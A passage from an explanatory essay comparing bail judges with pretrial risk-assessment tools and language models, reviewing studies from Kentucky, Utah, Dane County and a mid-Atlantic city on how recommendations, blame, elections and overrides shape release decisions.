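| PSA favored release, judge did not | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| PSA did not favor release, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| PSA did not favor release, judge did not | 29.0% | 30.3% |

When the PSA recommended release on recognizance, judges who could not see it released about 20 percent of defendants this way, and judges who could see it released about 28 percent. With thousands of cases in each group, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. When the PSA did not recommend release on recognizance, showing it to judges made almost no difference.

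Overall agreement rose by about six points, close to the figure in Dane County. Somewhat surprisingly, the PSA had no more influence on judges who worked only from written records than on a judge who held a hearing. But the places differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

The Utah figures give more support to advisory use than the Dane County ones. Showing the PSA led judges to release about five more people in every 100 on recognizance. Within two years, police arrested or cited about 16 percent of all defendants in the group without the PSA and 17 percent in the group with it. This difference could be chance, though the data are also compatible with a real increase of about two points. (These overall rates are rough calculations from the published table. Imai and colleagues use the data mainly to demonstrate a method for designing better scores, and warn that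 such raw figures cannot show which decisions were correct.)

Whether a tool makes a court harsher or more lenient depends partly on the judges who use it. A recommendation that is lenient by the standards of Utah's judges might be harsh by the standards of Dane County's. The two places may also have different local frameworks for turning scores into recommendations.

### A recommendation at 13 points

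In both trials, judges received a prediction and a recommendation together, so the results cannot show which changed their decisions. Albright separated the two in Kentucky, where judges already had the predictions when the legislature added a recommendation in June 2011. The recommendation favored release without cash bail for scores of 13 or less on the state's form, with none for scores of 14 or more.

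The study depends on defendants like Dale, who has 13 points. Someone with 14 points is barely riskier than he is, but only Dale gets the recommendation. If judges became more lenient in June 2011 toward people like Dale, but not toward people with 14 points, the recommendation is the likely reason.

A simple comparison after the law would not be enough, because 13 and 14 differed in other ways. Judges heard "moderate risk" for one and "high risk" for the other, and people with 14 points were more likely to have a prior felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law as well. Albright therefore measured the gap between 13 and 14 in each period and subtracted one from the other, using data on about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013:

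| | How much more often a 13 got release without cash bail than a 14 |
|---|---|
| Before the law | 6.5 points |
| After the law | 12.7 points |
| Difference | 6.2 points |

Only about 16 percent of people who scored 14 points got release without cash bail, so an extra 6.2 percentage points is a relative increase of about 40 percent.

This may slightly overstate the effect. The law also required judges to consider the risk band, which some had previously ignored. From how judges treated people on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same, Albright estimated that they had already used the bands in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the rest gives an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 percent. (Reporting on an earlier version of the research, McKay gave a figure of 50 percent.)

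Another check looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had zero points. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from the words "low risk." Before the law, judges released about 66 percent of them without cash bail, and the recommendation raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

### Blame

In Kentucky, the recommendation affected judges' decisions even though they already had the information about risk, which suggests that it did more than inform them. Albright's explanation is that judges could share the blame with the legislature if a release went wrong.

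In Albright's model, a judge makes the earlier comparison between *h* and *m*, but with harm to the judge's own reputation. Suppose that being blamed for a missed court date is five times as bad for a judge as being criticized for holding someone unnecessarily. If everyone given cash bail stays in jail, the judge will set bail whenever the chance of a missed date is above 1/5, or 20 percent. If the legislature takes half the blame, the threshold rises to 40 percent. The judge now releases someone with a 30 percent chance of missing court, although the judge's opinion of the risk has not changed.

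This is plausible, and some judges talk this way. Albright cites reports that after changes to the bail law, judges in New York City routinely told the court they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. But the Kentucky data do not show what the judges were thinking. They may have followed the recommendation because they thought elected legislators should set bail policy, or because they had to give a reason if they departed from the recommendation. All three explanations suggest that a recommendation can change decisions without improving anyone's forecast.

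Albright also describes a study by David Hausman of US immigration detention, in which release rates fell by half after officials removed a risk tool's option to recommend release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the recommendation, but the result fits the Kentucky pattern.

Judges can still reject most recommendations even when the relative effect is large. After the law, roughly 29 percent of people with 13 points were released without cash bail. Judges rejected the recommendation for the other seven in ten or so, which means Dale would probably still have had to pay.

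### The effect wears off

Albright's data end two years after the law. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) followed Kentucky's judges for longer, using records of more than a million criminal cases. The law considerably changed how judges set bail, but only slightly increased the share of people released. These changes eroded as judges returned to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reported that the rate of release without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, but that more than half of this increase had disappeared by early 2016.

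Bail decisions can change by more than release rates do, because many people who would once have had to pay bail could afford it. Waiving bail saves them money, but they would have been released either way.

The decline is hard to explain if recommendations work by shifting blame, because the recommendation was still state law in 2016 and judges could still have pointed to it. Perhaps the protection seemed weaker once the law was no longer new, or perhaps judges had complied at first because court officials were pressing them to. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) attributes the decline to fading support from the court bureaucracy. Kentucky also replaced its form with the PSA in mid-2013, which makes the later years harder to interpret.

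Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased after the law, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped the tool would help judges choose better. With or without a score, judges can release more people if they accept more failures. A tool that improved their choices would let them release more people without more failures, or the same number with fewer failures. In Kentucky, judges mostly seem to have become more lenient for a while.

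That may still have been worthwhile. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and by the earlier standard the extra failures were justified if they did less harm than the jail time they replaced. But an official could have pursued the same aim without a formula, by telling judges to set bail less often.

### What judges say they do

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023, and watched about 50 hours of hearings in one of those courts. Most of the judges found scores useful but did not entirely trust them. They relied on a score in some cases and dismissed it in others, often for reasons that had little to do with its likely accuracy.

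Lack of time was one reason judges relied on a score. A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown normally wanted to know why someone had scored high, but when he was in a hurry he went straight to the number because "I don't have time to go through all the file". Another judge found scores helpful only when they were very high or very low, because she learned nothing unexpected from a middling one.

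Judges most often departed from a score when it conflicted with their own view of the charge or the person. Judge Garcia rejected a high score for a 62-year-old accused of possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. She also worried that the tool did not account for extended magazines, which let a gun hold more ammunition. In a case involving an extended magazine, Esthappan later watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing his client's low score and order the man detained.

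Both decisions might be sensible. An old record may say little about a 62-year-old, and the tool leaves out the type of weapon. But a judge who departs from the score whenever it feels wrong may also restore the habits the tool was supposed to correct. Kleinberg and colleagues found that New York's judges gave too much weight to the current charge, and many of Esthappan's judges used that charge to decide whether to believe a score.

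Judges also used scores to deflect criticism. Judge Hall admitted that when a victim wanted someone locked up, the score could serve as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". When a score was inconvenient, judges would begin a sentence with "despite" the score and briefly give their own reason. Judges in one county spoke of a newspaper rule, meaning they didn't want to read about today's decision in tomorrow's paper.

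Esthappan concludes that scores give judges more discretion and help them justify harsh decisions. The interviews clearly support the first claim but give less support to the second, since Judge Hall used the score to release people and Judge Garcia rejected a score that was too harsh. Esthappan acknowledges that the study relies on judges' own accounts and can't measure how scores affect who goes to jail.

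Those accounts may also exaggerate the influence of scores. Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues in which 79 percent of judges said their decisions were always or often consistent with a tool's recommendations. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the recommendations most of the time when the judge had not seen them. Judges may therefore be right that they usually agree with a tool, even if it rarely changes their decisions.

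### Before an election

If fear of blame affects how judges use scores, it should matter most just before an election. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior shortly afterward.

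The judges did not use the tool better during the campaign. Missed court dates and new crimes changed little, so detaining more people appears to have brought little benefit. Detaining the people a tool rates high risk should prevent at least some of these, but the number may have been too small to notice.

This fits Albright's explanation, but the result for defendants is the opposite. In Kentucky the safe choice was to follow a recommendation to release, while near an election it was to follow a recommendation to detain. A court that wants recommendations to reduce jailing should be careful about recommending detention, since judges may find that recommendation hardest to resist when they are most afraid. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research advises leaving detention out of the grid, which avoids pushing judges toward it.

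Judges can also get harsher when public attention makes them nervous and a tool advises leniency. Esthappan and Albright both cite other work by the same three economists, in which judges made harsher decisions after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. That arrest didn't make the new defendants any riskier, but it may have made releasing them feel more dangerous to a judge's career.

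### Sentencing in Virginia

Research on sentencing shows similar patterns. But a sentencing judge may care about punishment as well as risk, so departing from a risk score is not necessarily a mistake.

In 2003, Virginia introduced a sentencing tool that recommends alternatives to jail or prison for low-risk people. In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, a progressive legal organization, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac reported that the tool had little or no effect on how many people the state incarcerated, even though it recommended less incarceration for many people. Some judges followed the recommendations closely, and others hardly at all. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) also found that judges varied widely in their use of risk assessment at sentencing, and the judges it surveyed were divided about whether they wanted it.

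According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, a later study of the same tool by Stevenson and Doleac found that its influence on judges declined over time, as in Kentucky. Judges also departed from the tool's recommendations in consistent ways. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than recommended, while Black defendants tended to get longer ones.

Some of these departures may reflect values rather than bad forecasts. A judge might be lenient toward a young man because he seems less to blame for his crime, even though youth makes him more likely to commit another. Dale's age raises a similar difficulty, since the PSA gives him two points for being under 23. The longer sentences that judges gave Black defendants are harder to justify, although the judges may have been responding to something the researchers could not observe.

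### Do judges trust scores too much or too little?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the research does not show judges simply accepting the score, and that the tools have had modest effects at most. A common fear is that judges with a few minutes for each case might do so because of automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves.

There is strong evidence that judges neglect scores rather than treat them as authorities to obey. In Utah, judges who saw the PSA rejected about 72 percent of its recommendations to release. Kentucky's judges rejected most recommendations for people like Dale even soon after the law, and then became less receptive.

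Algorithms also had limited influence in experiments with members of the public. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their forecasts of reoffending in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's assessment made more accurate forecasts than people who did not, but were significantly less accurate than the algorithm itself. The participants had no voters or newspapers to worry about and no defendant in front of them, so the experiments are better evidence of how people combine advice with their own opinions than of how a courtroom works.

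Judges who ignore most of a tool's advice can still trust it too much when they follow it. Suppose a tool gives bad advice in 20 of 100 cases. A judge who follows it in 30 cases, including all 20 of the bad ones, ignores most of the advice but is misled in every case where the advice is bad.

The clearest test for overtrust is to look at cases in which the advice was known to be wrong. Albright describes such a study of sentencing guidelines by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl. Officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, and their mistakes affected the sentences that judges imposed. The guidelines were not a risk score, but they were advice that judges could have corrected, and some people evidently got the wrong sentence because of a miscalculation. A clerk who gives Dale points for someone else's missed court date could cause similar harm.

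Judge Brown's habit of turning to the score when he is rushed is also a warning, as is the election study, in which judges followed advice to detain more often without any clear benefit to the public. The evidence suggests that judges give scores too little weight when the scores favor release, and may give them too much when they are hurried or afraid. Training judges to trust the tool more would help with the first problem but could make the second worse.

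The average effect on jailing may be larger than it was in the trials, but the evidence for that is poor. The review by Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies and found that using tools was associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). For a court that had been jailing 40 of every 100 people, this would mean jailing about 30. But the reviewers rated more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias.

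### Who benefits from a judge's discretion?

A tool that treats two people alike can still have unequal effects if judges follow it for one and override it for the other. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 Black and 100 white defendants with the same scores. If judges release 60 of the white defendants and 40 of the Black ones, the result is unequal even if the tool has no racial bias, and an audit of the tool alone would not reveal the disparity.

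In Green and Chen's experiment, seeing the algorithm's assessment reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on forecasts for high-risk defendants differed by race. The longer sentences for Black defendants in Virginia suggest that something similar can happen with real judges. But the Dane County trial found no significant change in errors for white or non-white defendants, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite Lawson and colleagues' review of 21 articles, which found little evidence that tools widen racial and ethnic disparities. The reviewers said that few of the studies were of high quality.

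The evidence from Kentucky is disputed. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says the state's pretrial tool increased racial disparities in release. Stevenson, however, found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for trends that differed across the state.

Both could be right, because a statewide gap can widen without any judge treating Black and white defendants differently. For example, a rural county might have 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and a city 50 of each. At first, judges in both places release 30 percent of each group. After a new recommendation, the rural judges release 50 percent of each group and the city judges 35 percent. The combined release rate, which was 30 percent for both groups, is now about 45 percent for white defendants and 38 percent for Black defendants.

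The Black defendants in this example are worse off than they would be if the city's judges followed the recommendation as often as rural judges do. Adjusting the formula would not help them, and neither would correcting bias in individual judges, since nobody in the example is biased. The state would have to persuade the city's judges to use the recommendation, or limit their freedom to ignore it.

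## Would the tool decide better alone, or do judges' overrides help?

Full automation and presumptive use both limit judges' freedom to override a tool, which makes sense only if judges tend to use that freedom badly. Two studies of real courts have tested whether they do, and the results seem to conflict. About nine in ten judges did worse than the tool in one study, while the tool did worse than the judge in the other.

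### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city had built its own tool, which scored each person's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. It recommended jail for everyone who scored 6 on new-arrest risk, about 16 percent of cases, and some form of release for everyone else.

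Judges could override these recommendations for any reason. They jailed 12 percent of the people whom the tool recommended releasing, and released 54 percent of those whom it recommended jailing. (People who stayed in jail because they could not pay bail count as jailed.)

Most judges decided from a printed report before the hearing, which took place over video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The report gave the scores and the facts used to calculate them. It also included information the tool did not use, such as details of the charge, whether the person had a home or a telephone, and sometimes a pretrial officer's warning that the person was a threat to someone.

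A judge may override a tool because she disagrees about who is risky, or because she wants to jail more or fewer people than the tool's designers did. Only the first is a claim to predict better. To isolate it, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. Here is the method with invented numbers:

1. A judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 fail, meaning that they miss court or police arrest them again.
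2. Rank the 100 by the tool's score and release the 80 with the lowest scores. The tool now frees as many people as the judge did, so any difference in failures comes from the choice of people.
3. Nobody can count the failures among those 80 directly, because the judge jailed some of them. But other judges saw similar people, since the shift schedule assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Among defendants with equally low scores, some judges released 85 percent, others 95 percent and a few nearly everyone. Extending this trend to 100 percent gives an estimate of how often the whole group would fail.
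4. If the estimate is 11 failures among the 80, the judge's disagreements with the tool led to two extra failures.

A judge who overrides the tool often, but only because she is more lenient, would do exactly as well as the tool in this comparison.

### Most judges did worse than the tool

Overrides raised the failure rate among released people by an average of 2.4 percentage points, to about 16 percent. Angelova and colleagues calculate that following the tool's ranking would have prevented about 300 failures a year with the same number of people in jail. They estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did worse than releasing the same number of people at random.

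Angelova, Dobbie and Yang published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, again reporting the 90 and 10 percent figures and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The 2.4-point figure and the exact share of judges who did worse than random come from the 2023 version. That share is less certain than the 90 percent figure, with a margin of error from about 40 percent to nearly all of the judges.

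A simpler pattern in the data also counts against the judges. Some released just over 70 percent of defendants and others more than 95 percent, yet defendants released by lenient judges failed no more often than those released by strict judges. If strict judges had been jailing the riskiest defendants, the ones they released should have failed less often.

Angelova and colleagues found that releasing everyone would have produced a lower failure rate than the judges did, 14.7 percent instead of 15.9, but more failures overall. Of every 100 people arrested, judges released 83, of whom about 13 failed. If all 100 had been released, about 15 would have failed. Jailing 17 people therefore prevented one or two failures, which by the earlier standard is worthwhile only if one failure is worse than roughly 11 jail stays. This calculation is rough because the 14.7 percent could be off by two points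 in either direction, so the judges could have prevented more failures than this estimate suggests.

The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues allowed for other aims the judges might have had, such as preventing violence. They repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new arrests and only violent arrests, and then with each failure weighted by its cost to society. With the weighting, 91 percent of judges did worse than the tool. Judges who predicted better than the tool also tended to have smaller racial gaps in how they treated people who posed the same risk, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

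The study tests judges who mostly decided before they saw the defendant, so it is much weaker evidence about overrides that follow a real hearing. The Texas magistrate released a man after learning that he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. A judge reading a report might never find that out.

### What the better judges did differently

For their closer comparisons, Angelova and colleagues counted a judge as "high-skill" unless they were at least 90 percent sure that the judge did worse than the tool. This definition is generous, but the group as a whole beat the tool, with a failure rate 1.5 points lower. The other judges' failure rate was 3.5 points higher than the tool's.

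The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the weaker ones did, at similar risk scores, and gave similar weight to the facts that the tool also used. Experience, political party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not predict which group a judge was in. The only background trait that did was past work as a police officer, which made a judge about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

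Better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the tool ignored. Weaker judges were harsher toward people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither was a good sign of risk. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whom a pretrial officer had warned about, though both facts predicted failure. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones said they gave less weight to race and more to mental health, drug problems and what the defendant could afford.

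The weaker judges also became harsher after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant whom police had arrested for serious violence during pretrial release, while the better judges did not. The weaker judges' release rate was about 12 percentage points lower two shifts later, according to a graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of the study.

There is only weak evidence that the better judges' advantage came from reasons a court could write down and teach. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate these judges, using what they could code from the printed reports, and it captured almost none of the 1.5-point advantage. The judges either noticed things missing from the data or combined the facts in ways the model did not reproduce.

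The stronger judges may instead have been better at helping people succeed on release, rather than at predicting who would fail. At the same level of risk, they were more likely than the weaker judges to require defendants to accept supervision, get drug or alcohol treatment, or stay away from a victim, and less likely to set cash bail. If supervision and treatment prevented some failures, these judges would seem to have predicted better even if they had not.

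### The tool alone in Dane County

The Dane County trial gives a less flattering picture of the tool. Nobody there let the tool decide, but Ben-Michael and colleagues knew its recommendation in every case, which is enough to say something about how it would have done alone. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the judge and the tool disagree about 280 people:

| | Judge chose a signature bond | Judge set cash bail |
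|---|---|---|
| **Tool favored a signature bond** | Same decision | 100 people; nobody knows how they would have behaved on a signature bond |
| **Tool favored cash bail** | 180 people: 130 stayed out of trouble and 50 were arrested | Same decision |

The judge and the tool make the same errors where they agree, so only their disagreements matter in comparing them. The tool would have set unnecessary cash bail for the 130 people who stayed out of trouble, and would have spared at most 100 people for whom the judge set it. Even if all 100 would have stayed out of trouble without cash bail, the tool would have made at least 30 more unnecessary bail decisions than the judge.

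It's unclear whether the tool would have made fewer mistaken releases than the judge. It would have avoided 50 of the judge's, but it might have added up to 100 new ones, so its total could be anywhere from 50 lower to 50 higher.

In the real results, the tool alone would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, but the data were too uncertain to show which would have made more mistaken releases. For non-white defendants, the tool's total error rate was also clearly higher than the judge's.

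### Weighing the two kinds of error

To decide between the judge and the tool, someone has to say how bad one error is compared with the other. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people in the example would have committed a new crime if released on a signature bond. Suppose also that the judge and the tool share 130 mistaken releases and 40 unnecessary bail decisions in the cases where they agree. The totals per 1,000 people are then:

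| | Mistaken releases (false negatives) | Unnecessary cash bail (false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 180 | 120 |
| Tool | 150 | 170 |

The tool prevents 30 mistaken releases at the price of 50 unnecessary bail decisions. Let *w* be the harm of one unnecessary bail decision, measured in mistaken releases. The tool does less harm than the judge if

150 + 170*w* < 180 + 120*w*

which means that *w* must be below 30/50, or 0.6. Someone who thinks that unnecessary bail is half as bad as a mistaken release should prefer the tool. Someone who thinks that the two are equally bad should prefer the judge.

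This method treats cash bail as harmless whenever the person would otherwise have been arrested, which favors whichever side sets bail more often. In the example, the tool imposes bail on 80 more people and prevents 30 arrests. Under the earlier standard, which counts the harm of every restriction, the tool is better only if one bail decision is less than 0.375 (30/80) times as bad as one arrest.

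In the Dane County data, the judge was clearly preferable to the tool when an unnecessary bail decision was weighted at least 1.78 times as heavily as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the comparison was inconclusive. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool was clearly preferable. Their summary, that the judge is better when the two errors are about equally bad, slightly overstates the result because a ratio of 1 falls in the inconclusive range.

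In a 2024 draft, Ben-Michael and colleagues put the threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates but only 0.35 for violent arrests. Violence is so rare that the tool's extra bail decisions could prevent very little of it, so even someone who worries much more about violence than about unnecessary bail should prefer the judge.

The value of *w* is a political choice that no experiment can settle. Local officials make that choice, perhaps without noticing, when they fill in a release conditions matrix. Under an advisory system, each judge can substitute a different value, so a defendant's chances of release depend partly on who is on duty. Automation would apply one value to everyone, which is fairer in one respect, but a badly chosen value would do much more harm because no judge could soften its effects.

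### How both studies can be right

Angelova and colleagues tested how well a tool ranks people by risk. They moved its cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so a badly placed cut-off could not worsen the tool's results. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a tool with the cut-offs Dane County had chosen, under which it recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it.

A tool can rank people perfectly and still make more errors than a judge. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants will fail if released. The tool gives those 20 the highest scores, but local officials have set it to recommend bail for the top 40, so it makes 20 unnecessary recommendations. A judge who is less good at telling who will fail sets bail for 20 people, of whom 12 would have failed. The judge misses eight people who would have failed and sets bail unnecessarily for eight others, which makes 16 errors against the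 tool's 20. Recommending bail for only the top 20 would eliminate the tool's errors, but the judge's errors come from misjudging who is risky, and a different cut-off wouldn't fix that.

In the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, the tool recommended jailing about 16 percent of defendants, and judges jailed about 17 percent. Following the tool automatically there, with its existing cut-off, would have changed which defendants went to jail much more than it changed the number jailed.

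The courts also differed in other ways. The Dane County results concern a single judge, who held a hearing. In the cases used to measure unaided decisions, the judge had not seen the tool's output. If one judge in ten can decide better than a tool, this judge may be among that tenth. The courts also used different tools, and cash bail in Dane County did not always lead to jail.

Evidence that a tool ranks defendants well by risk is not enough to justify automating the decision. Before a court makes a tool's recommendations binding, it needs to compare them with its own judges' decisions, using the cut-offs it will apply. If the tool does poorly, the court may have reason to change the cut-offs before giving up on the tool.

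### Would bail change what the person does?

Both studies count cash bail or jail as correct if the person would have failed when released without it. This is too simple, because a restriction is useful only if it changes what happens. Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four types, according to whether police would arrest them again after each decision:

| Type | If released on recognizance | If the judge sets cash bail |
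|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

Dale could be a backlash case. If he can't pay $500 quickly, he may lose his warehouse job, and without an income he may be more likely to shoplift again. "Hopeless" means only that bail would not help. The same person might do well with drug treatment.

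A risk score cannot separate these types, since it predicts only what happens after release without bail. Consider two invented groups of 100 people:

| | Safe | Preventable | Backlash | Hopeless | Arrests if released | Arrests with cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Group B | 50 | 5 | 10 | 35 | 40 | 45 |

A perfectly calibrated tool would give both groups a risk of 40 percent, but cash bail prevents 30 arrests in Group A and causes five in Group B. A court that sets bail for everyone above 35 percent will set it for both groups, and its tool will still pass every test of accuracy.

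Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that would estimate how likely a defendant is to belong to each type. A court would then assign a loss to every combination of type and decision and choose the decision with the lowest expected loss. The losses can include regret, an extra penalty for setting bail when release would have worked. They can also distinguish bail that prevented a crime from bail that made no difference.

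Nobody can observe a defendant's type, because a judge cannot both release a person and set bail. Researchers can estimate averages by comparing similar people who received different decisions, but only if they know everything that influenced the judge. Imai and colleagues think this condition plausibly holds in Utah, where judges worked entirely from files that the researchers also had. They used a language model to turn police officers' written accounts into data. In most courts, a judge also sees the defendant and hears from lawyers, so the method would be less reliable there.

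In the Utah trial, the results of this approach depended heavily on the assumed harms. The more harmful cash bail was assumed to be, the more often judges who saw the PSA did better than judges who did not, because Utah's judges set bail more readily than the tool recommended. In Dane County, the same assumption favors the judge over the tool. Someone who strongly dislikes cash bail therefore has reason to welcome the PSA's influence in Utah and resist it in Dane County.

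Nobody has yet built a triage score for a court. Imai and colleagues offer a way to evaluate decisions and leave building the tool to future work. Such a score may matter most for cash bail, since Angelova and colleagues cite research that found no evidence that having money at stake deters misconduct. If that is right, bail prevents failures mainly by detaining people who can't pay, and does little when people pay and go home.

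### Language models as bail judges

The PSA is a simple formula, and more capable software might do better. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore tested Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in April 2024. They told it to act as a judge in Dane County, gave it the facts that the PSA uses, and asked it to answer 0 for release or 1 for cash bail, followed by an explanation. Llama 3 would have imposed unnecessary cash bail far more often than the human judge in every group of defendants they examined, with no clear difference in mistaken releases.

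This result is weak evidence about language models in general. Llama 3 was given about a dozen facts and no police report, so it could not use the main strength of language models, reading text. It also had to answer before giving its reasons, and language models usually do better when they reason first. Current models are far more capable, but they might not predict much better from the same dozen facts. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a language model's predictions of reoffending for defendants in a sentencing dataset added nothing to what a standard statistical model could extract from the case records.

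Other recent studies give models richer material but test how well they predict courts' decisions. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) tested this by giving models that can process images case reports together with mugshots from bail cases. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) describes similar attempts in India to predict bail outcomes from text. If a court followed a model that predicted judges' decisions perfectly, it would jail the same people as the judges, including everyone they jailed by mistake. The model could save time and perhaps reduce some inconsistency, but its accuracy would not show that it was good at choosing whom to release.

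In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, another 2024 model, a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied precedent correctly and ignored sympathy, while sympathy influenced the judges. Ignoring sympathy is a virtue when the question is what the law says. But at a bail hearing, a judge moved by a defendant's poverty or mental illness might order treatment instead of unaffordable bail, as the better judges in the mid-Atlantic city tended to do.

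No published test seems to have compared a 2026 language model with bail judges by measuring what released defendants went on to do. Researchers could run such a test cheaply on the Utah files, which contain everything the judges read. Until someone does, claims that current language models would make better or worse bail decisions than judges are mostly guesses.

### Dividing cases between the tool and the judge

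A court can follow the tool in some cases and leave the rest to the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues sought a rule for when the Dane County judge should simply follow the PSA. Under their rule, the tool would replace the judge only where it did better even on the least favorable assumption about conduct nobody could observe. Like their rule for when to show the judge the PSA, it applies only to people with a violence flag and fairly high scores, so the judge would decide Dale's case.

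The guaranteed gain was only about four fewer errors in every 1,000 cases. The rule would also let the tool decide the cases in which it is most likely to recommend cash bail, which is the reverse of Kentucky's program of release without a judge. Most people on both sides of the debate object to detaining anyone on a score alone, and such a small gain is a poor reason to override that objection.

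If only a few judges improve on the tool, a court could also let them override it freely and hold the others to its recommendations. Skill seems to persist. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second fairly well. But they warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to assess individual judges reliably. A court that ranked its judges this way would misclassify some of them, and elected judges would probably object to the ranking.

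Angelova and colleagues suggest that courts could instead give judges regular feedback on the people they released, including facts that the tool leaves out. They also propose adding to the tool the information that skilled judges use. Feedback is the safer option, because nobody yet knows exactly what the skilled judges are doing.

A court could also treat overrides differently depending on their direction. In the mid-Atlantic city, people whom judges released against the tool's advice failed about 29 percent of the time, 14.8 percentage points more often than people released in line with it. The estimates above imply that about 9 percent of the people whom judges jailed against its advice would have failed if released, though the margin of error is wide. Someone who thinks one failure is as bad as five jail stays would conclude that judges were wrong on average in both directions. Someone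 who thinks one failure is as bad as three jail stays would object only to the jailing, and would want a presumption that made it hard to jail people against the tool's advice but easy to release them.

Under presumptive use, the tool's recommendation stands unless the judge gives reasons for overriding it. The mid-Atlantic study partly supports this arrangement, because most judges' overrides did harm on average, but it can't show whether requiring reasons would prevent the harmful overrides rather than the helpful ones. A court could find out by requiring written reasons for overrides in a random half of its cases and comparing the results with the other half.

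## Why keep a human judge at all, and when is the human check real?

If only accuracy mattered, each court could choose between its judges and its tool by experiment. Many people would want a human judge even if the tool were more accurate. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines their reasons and concludes that none supports a general right to a human decision. He first points out that people design, train and adjust every algorithm, so hardly any decision lacks human involvement. Anyone who demands a human decision must therefore want a person to act after the algorithm has assessed the particular defendant.

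### Someone who can listen

Huq cites a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that is difficult for his own view. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. The case of the Texas defendant who had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere is similar. The reason for his absence was missing from the record, and he told a magistrate who could act on it.

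Huq replies that a reviewer will also hear from people whom the machine classified correctly, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors. They will have stories too, some false, and the reviewer can't reliably tell the Elizabeths from the Catherines. People with more money or education may be more likely to appeal. If the form leaves out an important fact, Huq would rather fix the form for everyone than correct its results one case at a time.

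How much this matters depends on how often the machine is wrong. The invented violence flag described earlier marked 112 people, of whom police later arrested 15 for violence. A court that jailed all 112 would jail 97 of them needlessly. Suppose a hopeless reviewer tosses a coin for each person and frees half. The court now jails about 48 people needlessly and frees about eight whom police later arrest for violence, which makes 56 errors instead of 97. So even a reviewer with no insight at all can reduce errors if the rule is bad enough. (Whether the coin also reduces harm depends on how much worse a violent crime is than a jail stay.)

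Huq could answer that the court should stop jailing people because of the flag, which would leave only 15 errors. He would be right, and this supports his view that fixing a rule usually does more good than reviewing its results. But nobody can list every relevant fact on a form in advance. Huq expects that, over thousands of cases, even an open-ended standard such as dangerousness will settle into fixed sub-rules, so new facts will rarely matter. Evidence from Harris County partly supports this, since simple rules reproduced most of the magistrates' decisions. But no simple rule fit about 18 percent of the cases, and in some of those the magistrate had learned something that was missing from the database.

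Listening also takes time, and the defendant has to be able to speak. Kentucky's judges rule by telephone without the defendant on the line, and Utah's rule without talking to anyone, so defendants there miss one of the main benefits of having a human decide. But a current language model could ask Dale about his new job and check the answer with his employer. The need for someone to listen is therefore a better argument for a proper hearing than for a human judge.

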